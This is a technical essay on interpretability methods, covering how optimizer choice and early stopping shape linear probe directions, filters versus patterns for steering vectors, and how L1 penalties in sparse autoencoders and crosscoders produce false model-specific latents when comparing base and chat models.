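Baek and colleagues cite a proof that plain gradient descent keeps its L2 limit at any batch size. Most of their own analysis covers a batch size of 1 and a very slowly changing v. Many people use batches of 32 or 64, which fall between that case and the full batch. Readers therefore can't tell which norm shaped a probe just from a report that it "was trained with Adam".

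### Learning rates and deeper probes

The learning-rate schedule also matters, but less for linear probes than a recent result might suggest. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed Adam with ε = 0 and a learning rate proportional to t^α, for networks in which multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by z^L. For linear and ReLU networks without offsets, L is the number of layers. They found three regimes, separated by α = 1/L − 1 and α = 1/L − 1/2.

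| | Linear probe (L = 1) | Three-layer network (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm margin | α below 0 | α below −0.67 |
| Max-norm margin, under an extra condition | α from 0 to 0.5 | α from −0.67 to −0.17 |
| No fixed margin | α above 0.5 | α above −0.17 |

A linear probe with a decaying learning rate is in the top row, where Zhang and colleagues' result holds. With a constant rate, α = 0, the max-norm result holds if the direction of the gradient converges and none of its entries vanishes relative to the rest. Whether it holds otherwise is an open question. A linear probe would be in the bottom row only if its learning rate grew faster than √t, which nobody would choose.

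But for a three-layer network, the bottom row includes a constant learning rate. There the large gradients from early in training permanently fix the relative sizes of the entries of √v. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, and these step sizes depend on the starting point. Gronich and Vardi proved that in deep linear networks, no convex measure of the weights, including any squared norm, describes the solutions that all such runs approach. When researchers use small neural networks as probes, two runs on the same activations with the same settings but different starting weights can approach different solutions, and no single norm accounts for both.

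### Separating the optimizer from the data

Unpenalized probes on separable data are common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, so the optimizer determined each concept's direction.

The effect is visible in the weights. With stochastic gradient descent, the weights roughly followed a bell curve when the activations came from before the network's ReLU. For activations from after the ReLU, they had a sharp peak at zero, like a Laplace distribution with extra zeros. With Adam, the weights tended to form two peaks. The max-norm margin predicts this because it gives most weights the same size, with either sign. The extra zeros under gradient descent are probably a side effect of ReLU, which sets many activations to zero. If a neuron is zero on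 every training image, gradient descent never changes its weight. A researcher could easily mistake these zeros for evidence that few neurons carry the concept.

These histograms show that the choice of optimizer changes the weights, but not how much it changes the probe's direction or which probe is closer to the concept.

The same study's false-positive probes detected concepts missing from all their training images because certain things appear together in the photographs, such as cars with roads and horses with grass. The probes' average cosine with the ordinary probes was high for the same reason. It was 0.62, compared with only 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". The choice of optimizer can't explain this similarity, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe with the same software and settings.

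In another of their tests, which supports the same conclusion, replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones lowered the accuracy of logistic probes from 83% to 55%, and that of mean differences, which involve no optimizer, from 80% to 54%. If cheerful sentences are always true in the training data, no norm can show whether a probe should detect cheerfulness or truth, but more examples like the gloomy true sentence can.

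### Stopping early

These theorems describe endless training, but a real probe stops after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Under gradient descent, the probe's direction converges so slowly that it may never get close to the SVM solution. Even then, stopping early is approximately equivalent to an L2 penalty.

Least squares shows why. Start gradient descent at zero on half the average squared error, with centred activations, and consider an eigenvector of their covariance along which the variance is s. Let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. For small learning rates, the component of w along that eigenvector has reached the fraction

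1 − exp(−ts)

of its final value. A ridge penalty of strength λ reduces the same component to the fraction s/(s + λ), which for λ = 1/t equals ts/(1 + ts). Both fractions are close to ts when ts is small and close to 1 when it is large. At ts = 0.1 they are 0.095 and 0.091, at ts = 1 they are 0.63 and 0.50, and they never differ by more than about 30%. Stopping early therefore suppresses the same low-variance directions as an L2 penalty, and training ten times as long is like dividing λ by ten.

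The correspondence also holds approximately for the logistic loss. The table gives the angle between the probe and the truth axis for the same 200 sentences, with the gloomy true sentence labelled correctly.

| Training time t | Gradient descent stopped at t | L2 penalty with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6° | 44.6° |
| 10 | 44.0° | 43.7° |
| 100 | 40.2° | 39.1° |
| 1,000 | 29.0° | 29.3° |
| 10,000 | 20.2° | 21.8° |
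| 1,000,000 | 12.6° | 14.0° |

During training, the probe's direction starts near the mean difference, at 44.7°, and moves towards the SVM solution, at 0°. A probe trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 (t = 100) classifies all 200 sentences correctly but still responds almost as much to cheerfulness as to truth. The number of steps acts as a penalty strength, though papers seldom report it as one.

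The stopping rule also matters, and many researchers stop when held-out loss is lowest. Soudry and colleagues point out that this loss eventually rises even if the direction is still improving, because larger weights increase the loss on examples that are still misclassified. In an image network they trained without a penalty, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. For a probe, stopping at the lowest held-out loss will often select a direction nearer the mean difference than stopping at the lowest error rate.

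The objection is even weaker for Adam, because its implicit bias appears at the first step. If the weights start at zero and the classes are of equal size, the first step of gradient descent points along the mean difference. The first step of full-batch Adam moves every weight by the same amount, keeping only the signs of the mean difference. If the entries of the mean difference are normally distributed, these two steps are about 37° apart. A probe trained with Adam and stopped early is therefore closer to one with a limit on the max-norm than to one with an L2 penalty.

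None of these theorems covers L-BFGS, the default solver in scikit-learn, which uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and so follows a different path. The simplest way to remove the dependence on the optimizer is to add a small squared L2 penalty to the loss. The loss then has exactly one minimum, so gradient descent, L-BFGS, and Adam with a suitably decaying learning rate should all give the same probe if run to convergence. Researchers still have to choose the strength of the penalty, but they can report it as a single number.

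## Directions that detect a concept and directions that steer it

Researchers often interpret a fitted probe's weights as a picture of how the model represents the concept, and add those weights to activations as a steering vector. High accuracy doesn't justify either use, because the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the direction in which activations move when the concept is present. How much the two directions differ depends on everything else that varies in the activations.

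### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began training linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, start from a model of how the data arise:

x = ya + noise

Here y is +½ when the concept is present and −½ when it is absent. The vector a is the *pattern*, which records how much each neuron's activity changes between the two cases. The original measurements come from electrodes and brain scans, but the same algebra applies to neurons in a network. The noise is everything else that varies, including other concepts. If the noise has the same average in both classes, subtracting one class average from the other cancels it, and the mean difference is exactly a.

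A *filter* is a set of weights that extracts y from x. The best filter for separating the classes is Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance of the noise.

In one of their examples, the pattern is (3, 0) and Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. As in the ridge example, the second neuron has the same average in both classes but helps cancel noise in the first. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the second neuron twice as much weight as the first. If the classes are normally distributed and equal in size, this filter classifies 99% of activations correctly, compared with 93% for a probe that uses the mean difference as its weights.

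The direction with the largest gap between class averages can differ from the direction along which the classes overlap least. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the mean difference as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes". This is true of the gap between the class averages, which is 3 along the pattern and 1.34 along the filter. But the standard deviation within each class is 1.01 along the pattern and 0.29 along the filter, so the classes overlap less along the filter.

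Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula for converting a filter w into a pattern:

a ∝ Σₓw,

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score. The conversion is only as good as the probe. A strong L2 penalty already turns w towards the mean difference, and multiplying by Σₓ then overshoots towards the directions of highest variance. With labelled data, one can skip the probe and compute the covariance of each neuron with the label, which is proportional to the mean difference.

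A test of these claims used simulated 64-channel recordings in which a distractor partly overlapped the signal. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, it measured the correlation between the true pattern and the weights of logistic probes whose penalty strengths were chosen by cross-validation.

| Vector compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Probe weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
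| Probe weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Probe weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from any of these probes | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Both penalties helped, but all three probes had large weights on a region that contained only the distractor. These weights were stable across repetitions, so they would have passed a significance test.

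A sparse probe found with an L1 penalty is weak evidence that only a few neurons store a concept, because a filter and its pattern can have different numbers of non-zero entries. In the two-neuron example, the pattern has one non-zero entry and the best filter has two. A filter can also be sparser than its pattern. Suppose a one-neuron filter, (1, 0), extracts some other signal from activations with the same covariance matrix. By the formula, that signal's pattern is proportional to (1.02, −0.30), so both neurons change with the signal. Haufe and colleagues suggest putting the L1 penalty on the pattern instead, by predicting each neuron's activation from the extracted signal and penalizing those coefficients. That penalty assumes that few neurons change with the concept, which is closer to what people usually mean when they call a concept localized.

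### Adding a filter to an activation

Suppose a researcher edits the average activation without the concept, (−1.5, 0), so that the best filter gives it the score typical of activations with the concept. Adding the pattern (3, 0) achieves this and produces exactly the average activation with the concept. Adding (0.6, 1.2), which points along the filter, produces the same score with an edit less than half as long. But it leaves the first neuron at −0.9, still closer to its average without the concept, and pushes the second to 1.2, about three standard deviations above its average in either class. The researcher therefore can't tell from the filter's score which edit produced a realistic activation.

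Adding the filter to an activation can also change other concepts. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0), another concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the second varies widely and independently of truth. The best filter for truth is then close to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second direction, so a probe that uses it ignores the other concept. But this vector equals 1.25 times the truth direction minus 0.75 times the other direction, so steering with it makes the activation more "true" and also suppresses the other concept.

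*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses this geometry to argue against reading logistic regression weights as the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark studied the LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Mean-difference probes generalized to other datasets about as well as other probes. But when they edited activations to make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa, the mean-difference directions influenced its outputs more than the other probes' directions did.

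For detection, they recommend multiplying the mean difference by Σ⁻¹, but only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In the two-neuron example, if the correlation between the neurons changes sign in a new dataset, the filter (1, 2) adds noise instead of cancelling it, and its accuracy falls from 99% to 81%. The accuracy of the mean difference stays at 93%.

### Belrose's worst-case argument

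The examples so far assume that the pattern is the right direction to add. Whether it is depends on how later layers use the activation, which researchers rarely know. Belrose, in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, asks which edit is safest when researchers don't know this.

Suppose some later part of the model computes a linear readout, β·x + α, with unknown β. The argument assumes that this readout, used as a predictor of the researcher's labels, does better than a constant guess. The loss can be any convex function that never rises as the readout moves towards the correct label, which covers the logistic and hinge losses. It follows that β has a positive dot product with the mean difference δ:

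1. If β·δ were zero or negative, the readout's average would be no higher on examples with the concept than on examples without it.
2. Replacing each value of the readout with its class average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex.
3. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase the loss either, because each class then moves in the correct direction or stays put.
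4. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

Adding a vector u changes the readout by β·u. If u points along δ, every readout that the assumption permits increases. For any other direction, some permitted readout decreases. In the two-neuron example, the readout (1, −1) classifies 87% of activations correctly, but adding the filter (1, 2) lowers its value.

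The post fixes the L2 length of the edit, but unlike most results discussed so far, its conclusion holds for any norm. This is because the mean difference is the only direction in which an edit never lowers the output of a permitted readout. EleutherAI later extended the result to concept erasure, which removes a concept from the activations instead of adding it.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. A readout almost perpendicular to δ barely responds to an edit along δ. According to the post, if β is known, the most effective edit of a given L2 length points along β. Training a model to predict text may favor readouts that cancel noise, as a good probe does. If the model's readout were the best filter (1, 2), an edit along the filter would have 2.2 times the effect of an equally long edit along the mean difference.

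The assumption's weakness is also a drawback, because it permits every readout that predicts the labels, including readouts of things that merely accompany the concept. If true sentences in the training data are usually cheerful, adding the mean difference is guaranteed to raise both a truth readout and a cheerfulness readout.

### Patterns in image networks

Researchers can check a direction in an image network against a known answer. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They ran each image with and without the concept and treated the change in activation as the true direction. They then compared SVM weights with pattern-based vectors, which for two classes reduce to the mean difference.

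The SVM separated the classes better, as expected, but the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. Rescaling the neurons before training brought the SVM weights closer to the true direction, but never as close as the pattern-based vectors.

This is good evidence that a mean difference over unmatched images recovers the change the concept causes. But the choice of true direction favours the mean difference, since both are differences between activations with and without the concept. The alignment test doesn't show which direction the network's later layers respond to.

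A wrong direction can also reverse the conclusion of a test with concept activation vectors. The test takes the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the classifier's output, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each neuron's activation. If the gradient is (1, −1), the pattern (1, 0) from the two-neuron example gives +1 and the filter (1, 2) gives −1. A researcher who used the filter would report that the concept lowers the output, although the change the concept causes in the activations raises the output.

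### When a trained direction does better

The mean difference recovers the pattern only if everything else averages out, and often it doesn't. For Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the model's most likely completion of "The city of Paris is not in". A mean difference from the first dataset alone therefore mixes truth with likelihood.

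A trained probe can sometimes separate two correlated concepts if the dataset contains a few exceptions to the correlation, like the single gloomy true sentence in the earlier SVM example. But Haufe and colleagues point out that both patterns and filters fail to separate processes that always occur together, and that filters may also give weight to channels unrelated to either process. Marks and Tegmark propose better data as the remedy, and train on the original and negated statements together so that likelihood no longer tracks truth.

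Overlapping classes are another possible reason to train a classifier. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in that case because it optimizes discrimination. This reasoning is sound for detection, but applying it to steering assumes that the better detector also steers better, which the cosines between the two directions don't test.

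Von Rütte and colleagues steered four 7-billion-parameter models with mean-difference and logistic-regression vectors. They scored each vector by how much it changed the frequency of a concept relative to how much it damaged fluency. The mean difference had the higher average score in three of the four models, although logistic regression was the better detector. Better detection clearly went with better steering only for truthfulness.

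Part of the mean difference's advantage comes from compliance, a concept that nobody had labelled. They trained one vector for "appropriateness", meaning that the model answers harmless requests and refuses toxic ones. Steering with it made the models comply more, or refuse more, whatever the request. Their averages count this unintended effect as a separate concept, on which the mean difference scored 0.90 in the base Mistral model and logistic regression scored 0.17. Without compliance, the mean difference still leads in all four models, but its average score is only 0.245, against 0.201 for logistic regression. A direction that moves everything correlated with the labels would produce results like these. They also chose the best number of layers to edit separately for each vector, so gaps this small could be partly luck.

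### How closely the methods agree

The choice of direction matters less if the candidates are nearly the same. In the earlier comparison for honesty and compassion steering, the logistic regression and mean-difference directions had average cosines from 0.80 to 0.99. At 0.80, only 64% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other, so steering with them could have different effects.

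Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, compared more methods on Gemma 2 9B:

| Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 20° |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 31° |
| SVM | 0.80 | 37° |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 46° |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 73° |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.24 | 76° |

Fisher's discriminant gives the same direction as ridge regression with no penalty, so the penalty alone could account for the 30° between those two rows. The other probes' rankings also depend on their penalty strengths, so the rankings in the table are not fixed properties of the methods.

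The examples used to compute a mean difference can change its direction more than the extraction rule does. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, kept the rule and the samples fixed and varied only the prompt format. Their seven formats differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Cosines between the resulting vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others.

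Sampling was a smaller problem once there was enough data. Vectors from the same format varied widely with 5 to 30 training examples, but their cosine similarities exceeded 0.99 with 200 to 500. A mean difference can therefore be very stable across samples and still depend heavily on the prompt format, which has nothing to do with norms.

### Which vectors steer reliably

Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and attitudes. For each question they measured how much steering changed the gap between the scores of the two answers. On average, steering moved the model towards the intended answer, but for about a third of the questions it moved the model away. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

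If one fixed linear readout determined the answer, adding a vector u would shift that readout by the same amount, β·u, on every question, and either all the questions in a dataset would reverse or none would. In fact some reverse and others don't, which shows that the readout changes from prompt to prompt. The worst-case argument guarantees the sign of the effect on a fixed readout, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to individual answers.

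Two properties of the activations predicted which datasets would steer well:

- *Directional agreement.* Each training question gives one activation difference, between the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. The mean difference is the average of these. Steering worked better when the individual differences had high cosines with their average.
- *Separation.* Steering also worked better when the two classes overlapped little along the mean difference, measured by the gap between their averages relative to their spread.

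Both properties were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals, and they were correlated with each other. A researcher can compute them before steering, so they are a warning sign that is easy to check. However, the results come from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. All the vectors were mean differences, so the results don't show whether a trained direction would have reversed on the same questions.

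In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to behaviours that the model doesn't represent linearly, so a single added vector is too simple to steer them. That fits the data, but a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction, would also show low agreement. If so, the remedy would be to split the dataset.

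When examples with and without the concept separate poorly along the mean difference, the filter and the pattern can differ. The overlap may come from noise that a filter could cancel, or from a concept with no consistent direction. Comparing this separation with the separation along a probe, on held-out data, would help to distinguish the two cases. If the cause is such noise, the pattern may still be a good steering vector.

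### Limits on the size of an edit

The difference between filters and patterns is itself a consequence of a norm. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest edit v that raises the score of a readout w by a given amount. If "smallest" means the shortest L2 length, the solution points along w. If it means the smallest value of

vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

which charges more for moves in directions where activations rarely vary, the solution points along Σw. When the readout is the best filter, w = Σ⁻¹a, and Σw is the pattern a. So for a model that reads the concept with the best filter, an L2 limit on the edit returns the filter and a covariance-weighted limit returns the mean difference.

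An L2 limit assumes that moves of equal length are equally disruptive, and therefore that short moves keep activations natural. This is reasonable when activations vary about equally in every direction, but it is wrong in the two-neuron example, where a move of 1.2 is ordinary for the first neuron and extreme for the second.

Von Rütte and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, grew roughly with the square of the steering strength. Both the squared L2 penalty and the covariance-weighted penalty grow this way along any fixed direction, so only a comparison of different directions at equal length could show which one describes the damage better. They also found it important to rescale each edited activation to its original L2 length. This limits the length of the activation rather than the length of the edit, so the edit can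 change only the activation's direction.

The result of a comparison can even depend on the convention for reporting steering strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales mean differences, logistic regression weights and a third kind of vector to length one. The honesty and compassion study scales its vector so that a strength of 1 equals the gap between the class averages along that direction. In the two-neuron example, that gap is 3 for the mean difference and 1.34 for the filter. At the same nominal strength, the mean difference would therefore be more than twice as long as the filter under the second convention, but the same length under the first.

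**Limiting which tokens change.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two methods that change a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a logistic probe's boundary. One method moves the activation to a target value along the probe direction, and the other reflects it across the boundary. A malicious instruction lowered the Llama model's compassion score to 25 out of 100, compared with 81 under a benign one.

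| Method | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78 | 87 |
| Move to target | 75 | 91 |
| Reflect | 71 | 95 |

Uniform steering also lowered the model's results on three tests of general ability, while the reflecting method preserved them best. For honesty, the method that moves tokens to a target lowered general ability in the Llama model, because activations from neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary. The selective methods assume that a token on the wrong side of the boundary needs correcting, which was false for neutral text in this case.

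According to the study, the main advantage of logistic regression over the mean difference is that it already includes a boundary. This is a modest advantage, since von Rütte and colleagues got a boundary for the mean difference by fitting an offset afterwards.

A researcher can also build the edit from SAE latents, as v = Dz, and limit the L1 norm of z. This assumes that a few latents are enough to produce the behaviour. To first order, raising one score takes only one latent, as in the one-point example, and controlling five scores never requires changing more than five. A short list of latents therefore reflects the number of scores being controlled as well as the number of concepts involved, much as the number of training examples limits how many neurons an L1 probe can select.

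The L1 norm also gives equal weight to a one-unit change in any latent. Raising a latent by 10 is ordinary if it often reaches 50 but extreme if it never exceeds 2, so a limit that ignores these ranges can lead to an unnatural edit that changes very few latents. Dividing each change by the latent's typical strength would correct for this, just as the covariance-weighted limit corrects L2 length.

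Few studies seem to directly compare L2 and L1 limits on edits for the same behaviour. An informative comparison would match the two edits on their intended effect and then compare the damage each does to fluency and to unrelated behaviours. The edits can't be matched on size without first choosing one of the norms to measure it.

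## L1 penalties in sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

An L1 penalty on an SAE's code makes most latents inactive, but it also makes the active ones too weak. This inaccuracy is minor for many purposes, but it became a serious problem when researchers used an SAE-like dictionary to compare two models, because it made thousands of shared concepts look new.

### Sparse coding

The SAE objective comes from *sparse coding*, which began in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to find a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs with few active elements. The resulting dictionary vectors looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, the same patterns that many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This gave researchers reason to hope that a sparsity penalty could find meaningful parts without labels. Olshausen and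 Field tried several penalties, including L1, and got similar results.

The most direct penalty would be L0, the number of active latents, but it is hard to minimize. L0 doesn't change when a strength moves from 2 to 1.9, so its gradient is zero there and gradient descent can't reduce it. Trying every combination is also impossible, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 latents from a dictionary of 73,728. L1 is the closest convex substitute: for strengths between 0 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds L0. Its gradient is nonzero for every active latent, so gradient descent can reduce it, and it produces exact zeros for the same reason as in probes.

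An L0 penalty counts active latents, while an L1 penalty adds up their strengths. A latent with strength 10 therefore adds as much to the L0 penalty as one with strength 0.1, but 100 times as much to the L1 penalty. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) traces the false findings described below to this difference.

### Shrinkage

Suppose the dictionary has a single vector d of length one, and let a = d·x be the distance that the activation x extends along it. The squared error ‖x − zd‖² is then (a − z)² plus a term that doesn't depend on z. With an L1 penalty, the best strength z is the non-negative number that minimizes

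(a − z)² + λz.

The derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that value is negative and the best allowed strength is zero. So

z = max(0, a − λ/2).

An SAE's encoder can compute exactly this, with d as its weights and −λ/2 as its offset. The strength is too low because the squared error is almost flat near z = a, so lowering z slightly from there barely increases the error but reduces the penalty by λ per unit. The table compares the result for λ = 1 with a rule that sets strengths below 0.5 to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

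| True strength | With L1 penalty | With a threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

This effect is called *shrinkage*. Longer dictionary vectors could compensate for it, but the constraint on their length prevents this. Lowering λ reduces shrinkage but allows more weak, spurious activations. Castillo and colleagues showed that the lasso has the same trade-off.

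Several SAE designs avoid shrinkage by separating the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength:

- *Gated SAEs* use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first.
- *JumpReLU*, which penalizes L0, works like the last column of the table, with a learned threshold for each latent.
- *TopK* has no penalty, so nothing shrinks the k strengths that it keeps. A variant called *BatchTopK* keeps the n·k largest across a batch of n activations, so some activations can have more than k active latents and others fewer.

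These designs give better strengths for the active latents, though a concept can still be too weak to pass the threshold or make the top k. (A fixed k also brings its own assumption about how many concepts are active.)

Shrinkage hardly matters when a researcher identifies a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, because subtracting the same amount from every activation strength doesn't change the order of the texts. It does matter when a conclusion depends on whether a value is exactly zero.

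### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which only continues text, on conversations and instructions. *Model diffing* means finding out what this training changes inside the model. Model diffing could reveal an unwanted trait that nobody thought to test for.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder* for comparisons of this kind. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single code z. Each latent has one dictionary vector for the base model and another for the chat model, and the crosscoder uses these to rebuild the two activations separately. Training minimizes

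‖x_base − D_base z‖² + ‖x_chat − D_chat z‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖).

Multiplying each latent's strength by the lengths of its dictionary vectors replaces the usual constraint on those lengths, because lengthening the vectors and reducing the strength no longer lowers the penalty. The product zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the latent's contribution to a model's reconstruction, so the penalty is proportional to the size of that contribution in each model.

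If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has no use for a base vector, and the penalty should drive that vector to zero. Researchers therefore measure how specific a latent is to one model by comparing the lengths of its two vectors:

norm difference = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

A latent scores 1 if it has no base vector, 0 if it has no chat vector and 0.5 if the two are equally long. The usual rule counts a latent as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

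Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. Some of these had clear meanings, but most were not readily interpretable.

### How a shared concept can look new

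Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Let its latent have strength 1 whenever the concept is present, so that the dictionary vectors carry the difference. With λ = 1, their best lengths c and b minimize

(2 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + c + b.

Each length can be solved as a separate shrinkage problem, which gives c = 1.5 and b = 0. The latent now has the highest possible score, 1, even though the concept is present in both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this *complete shrinkage* in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

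In this example, the correct lengths would have given a score of 0.9, which is still just high enough to count as chat-only. The error is larger for weak concepts. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 should give a score of 0.69, but they shrink to 0.3 and 0, so the score is again 1.

The cause is that the penalty adds the two lengths, which amounts to taking the L1 norm of the pair. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the L2 norm, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Penalizing it shortens both vectors in the same proportion, so the score doesn't change.

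| Strengths (chat, base) | Correct score | Lengths and score with L1 | Lengths and score with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.5, 0; score 1 | 1.51, 0.30; score 0.90 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.3, 0; score 1 | 0.38, 0.24; score 0.69 |

They used the sum in all their experiments, and suggested the L2 version when finding model-specific latents isn't important. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also explain that the sum encourages latents to be exclusive to one model, and that a joint norm over both vectors doesn't produce such latents. In the calculation above, a concept absent from the base model would get a base vector of zero under either norm. But real activations contain noise and overlapping concepts, which leave short base vectors that only the sum removes completely. The clear gap between the three groups is therefore partly a result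 of the loss.

The L1 penalty can also split a shared concept between two latents. Suppose a concept always has strength 1 and is present on 100 tokens. On 70 it is present in both models, on 20 only in the chat model and on 10 only in the base model. An accurate description uses three latents, one for each situation, but a chat-only latent active on 90 tokens and a base-only latent active on 80 can reconstruct the activations equally well.

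| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (sum of lengths) | 170λ | 170λ |
| L2 version | 129λ | 170λ |
| Total number of activations (L0) | 100 | 170 |

The L1 penalty is the same because a shared latent pays for two vectors and a model-specific latent pays for one. If the dictionary has room to spare, nothing favours either solution. If it doesn't, the two-latent solution leaves a place for another concept and so allows a lower total loss. The dictionary then contains a "chat-only" latent for a concept that the base model also represents on 70 of the latent's 90 tokens. Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*. Counting active latents would favour the accurate description, as would the L2 version. (If the concept were always present in both models at once, one shared latent would do the work of two, and a full dictionary would favour it under L1 as well.)

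### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are real, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. For each latent, they computed how well its chat vector explains the *base* model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active. They chose the number β that minimizes

Σ ‖β·z·d_chat − x_base‖²,

where the sum runs over tokens and z is the latent's strength on each. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

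β = Σ z(d_chat·x_base) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ z²).

They then computed the same number for the chat model's activations and divided the first number by the second. This ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model represents and near 1 for one that both models represent equally. They call the method *latent scaling*.

That ratio doesn't reveal which fault occurred. To separate them, Minder and colleagues used the fact that the crosscoder splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error. If shrinkage has removed a latent's base vector, the concept is missing from the base reconstruction and remains in the error. If decoupling has occurred, other latents have already put the concept into the reconstruction. They therefore computed one ratio with the errors in place of the activations, leaving the latent's own contribution in the error, and another with the reconstructions.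 For the examples above, ignoring shrinkage in the decoupled case, the ratios are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (strengths 0.8 and 0.5) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (70 of 90 tokens shared) | 0 | 0.78 |

In practice, the ratios are rarely exactly zero, because in superposition a chat-specific direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the researchers also compared the methods across a range of thresholds. A high ratio is strong evidence against a latent being new, but it can't prove that the base model uses the concept, because a different base-model concept that points in a similar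 direction and occurs on the same tokens would also raise the ratio.

### The Gemma experiment

Minder and colleagues applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained two crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which ranks latents by their activation strength multiplied by the sum of their two vectors' lengths. They set both to about 100 active latents per token.

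| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents, by norm difference | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents that were false | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

A researcher using the L1 crosscoder and the norm rule would conclude that chat training added over three thousand concepts. For about two-thirds of them, latent scaling showed clear traces of the same direction in the base model (a ratio above 0.6).

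BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage because it limits how many latents are active and doesn't penalize the length of their dictionary vectors. Once a latent is selected, its two vectors can take whatever lengths fit best, which are 2 and 0.4 in the first example. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, which uses two of the allowed active latents when one would be enough.

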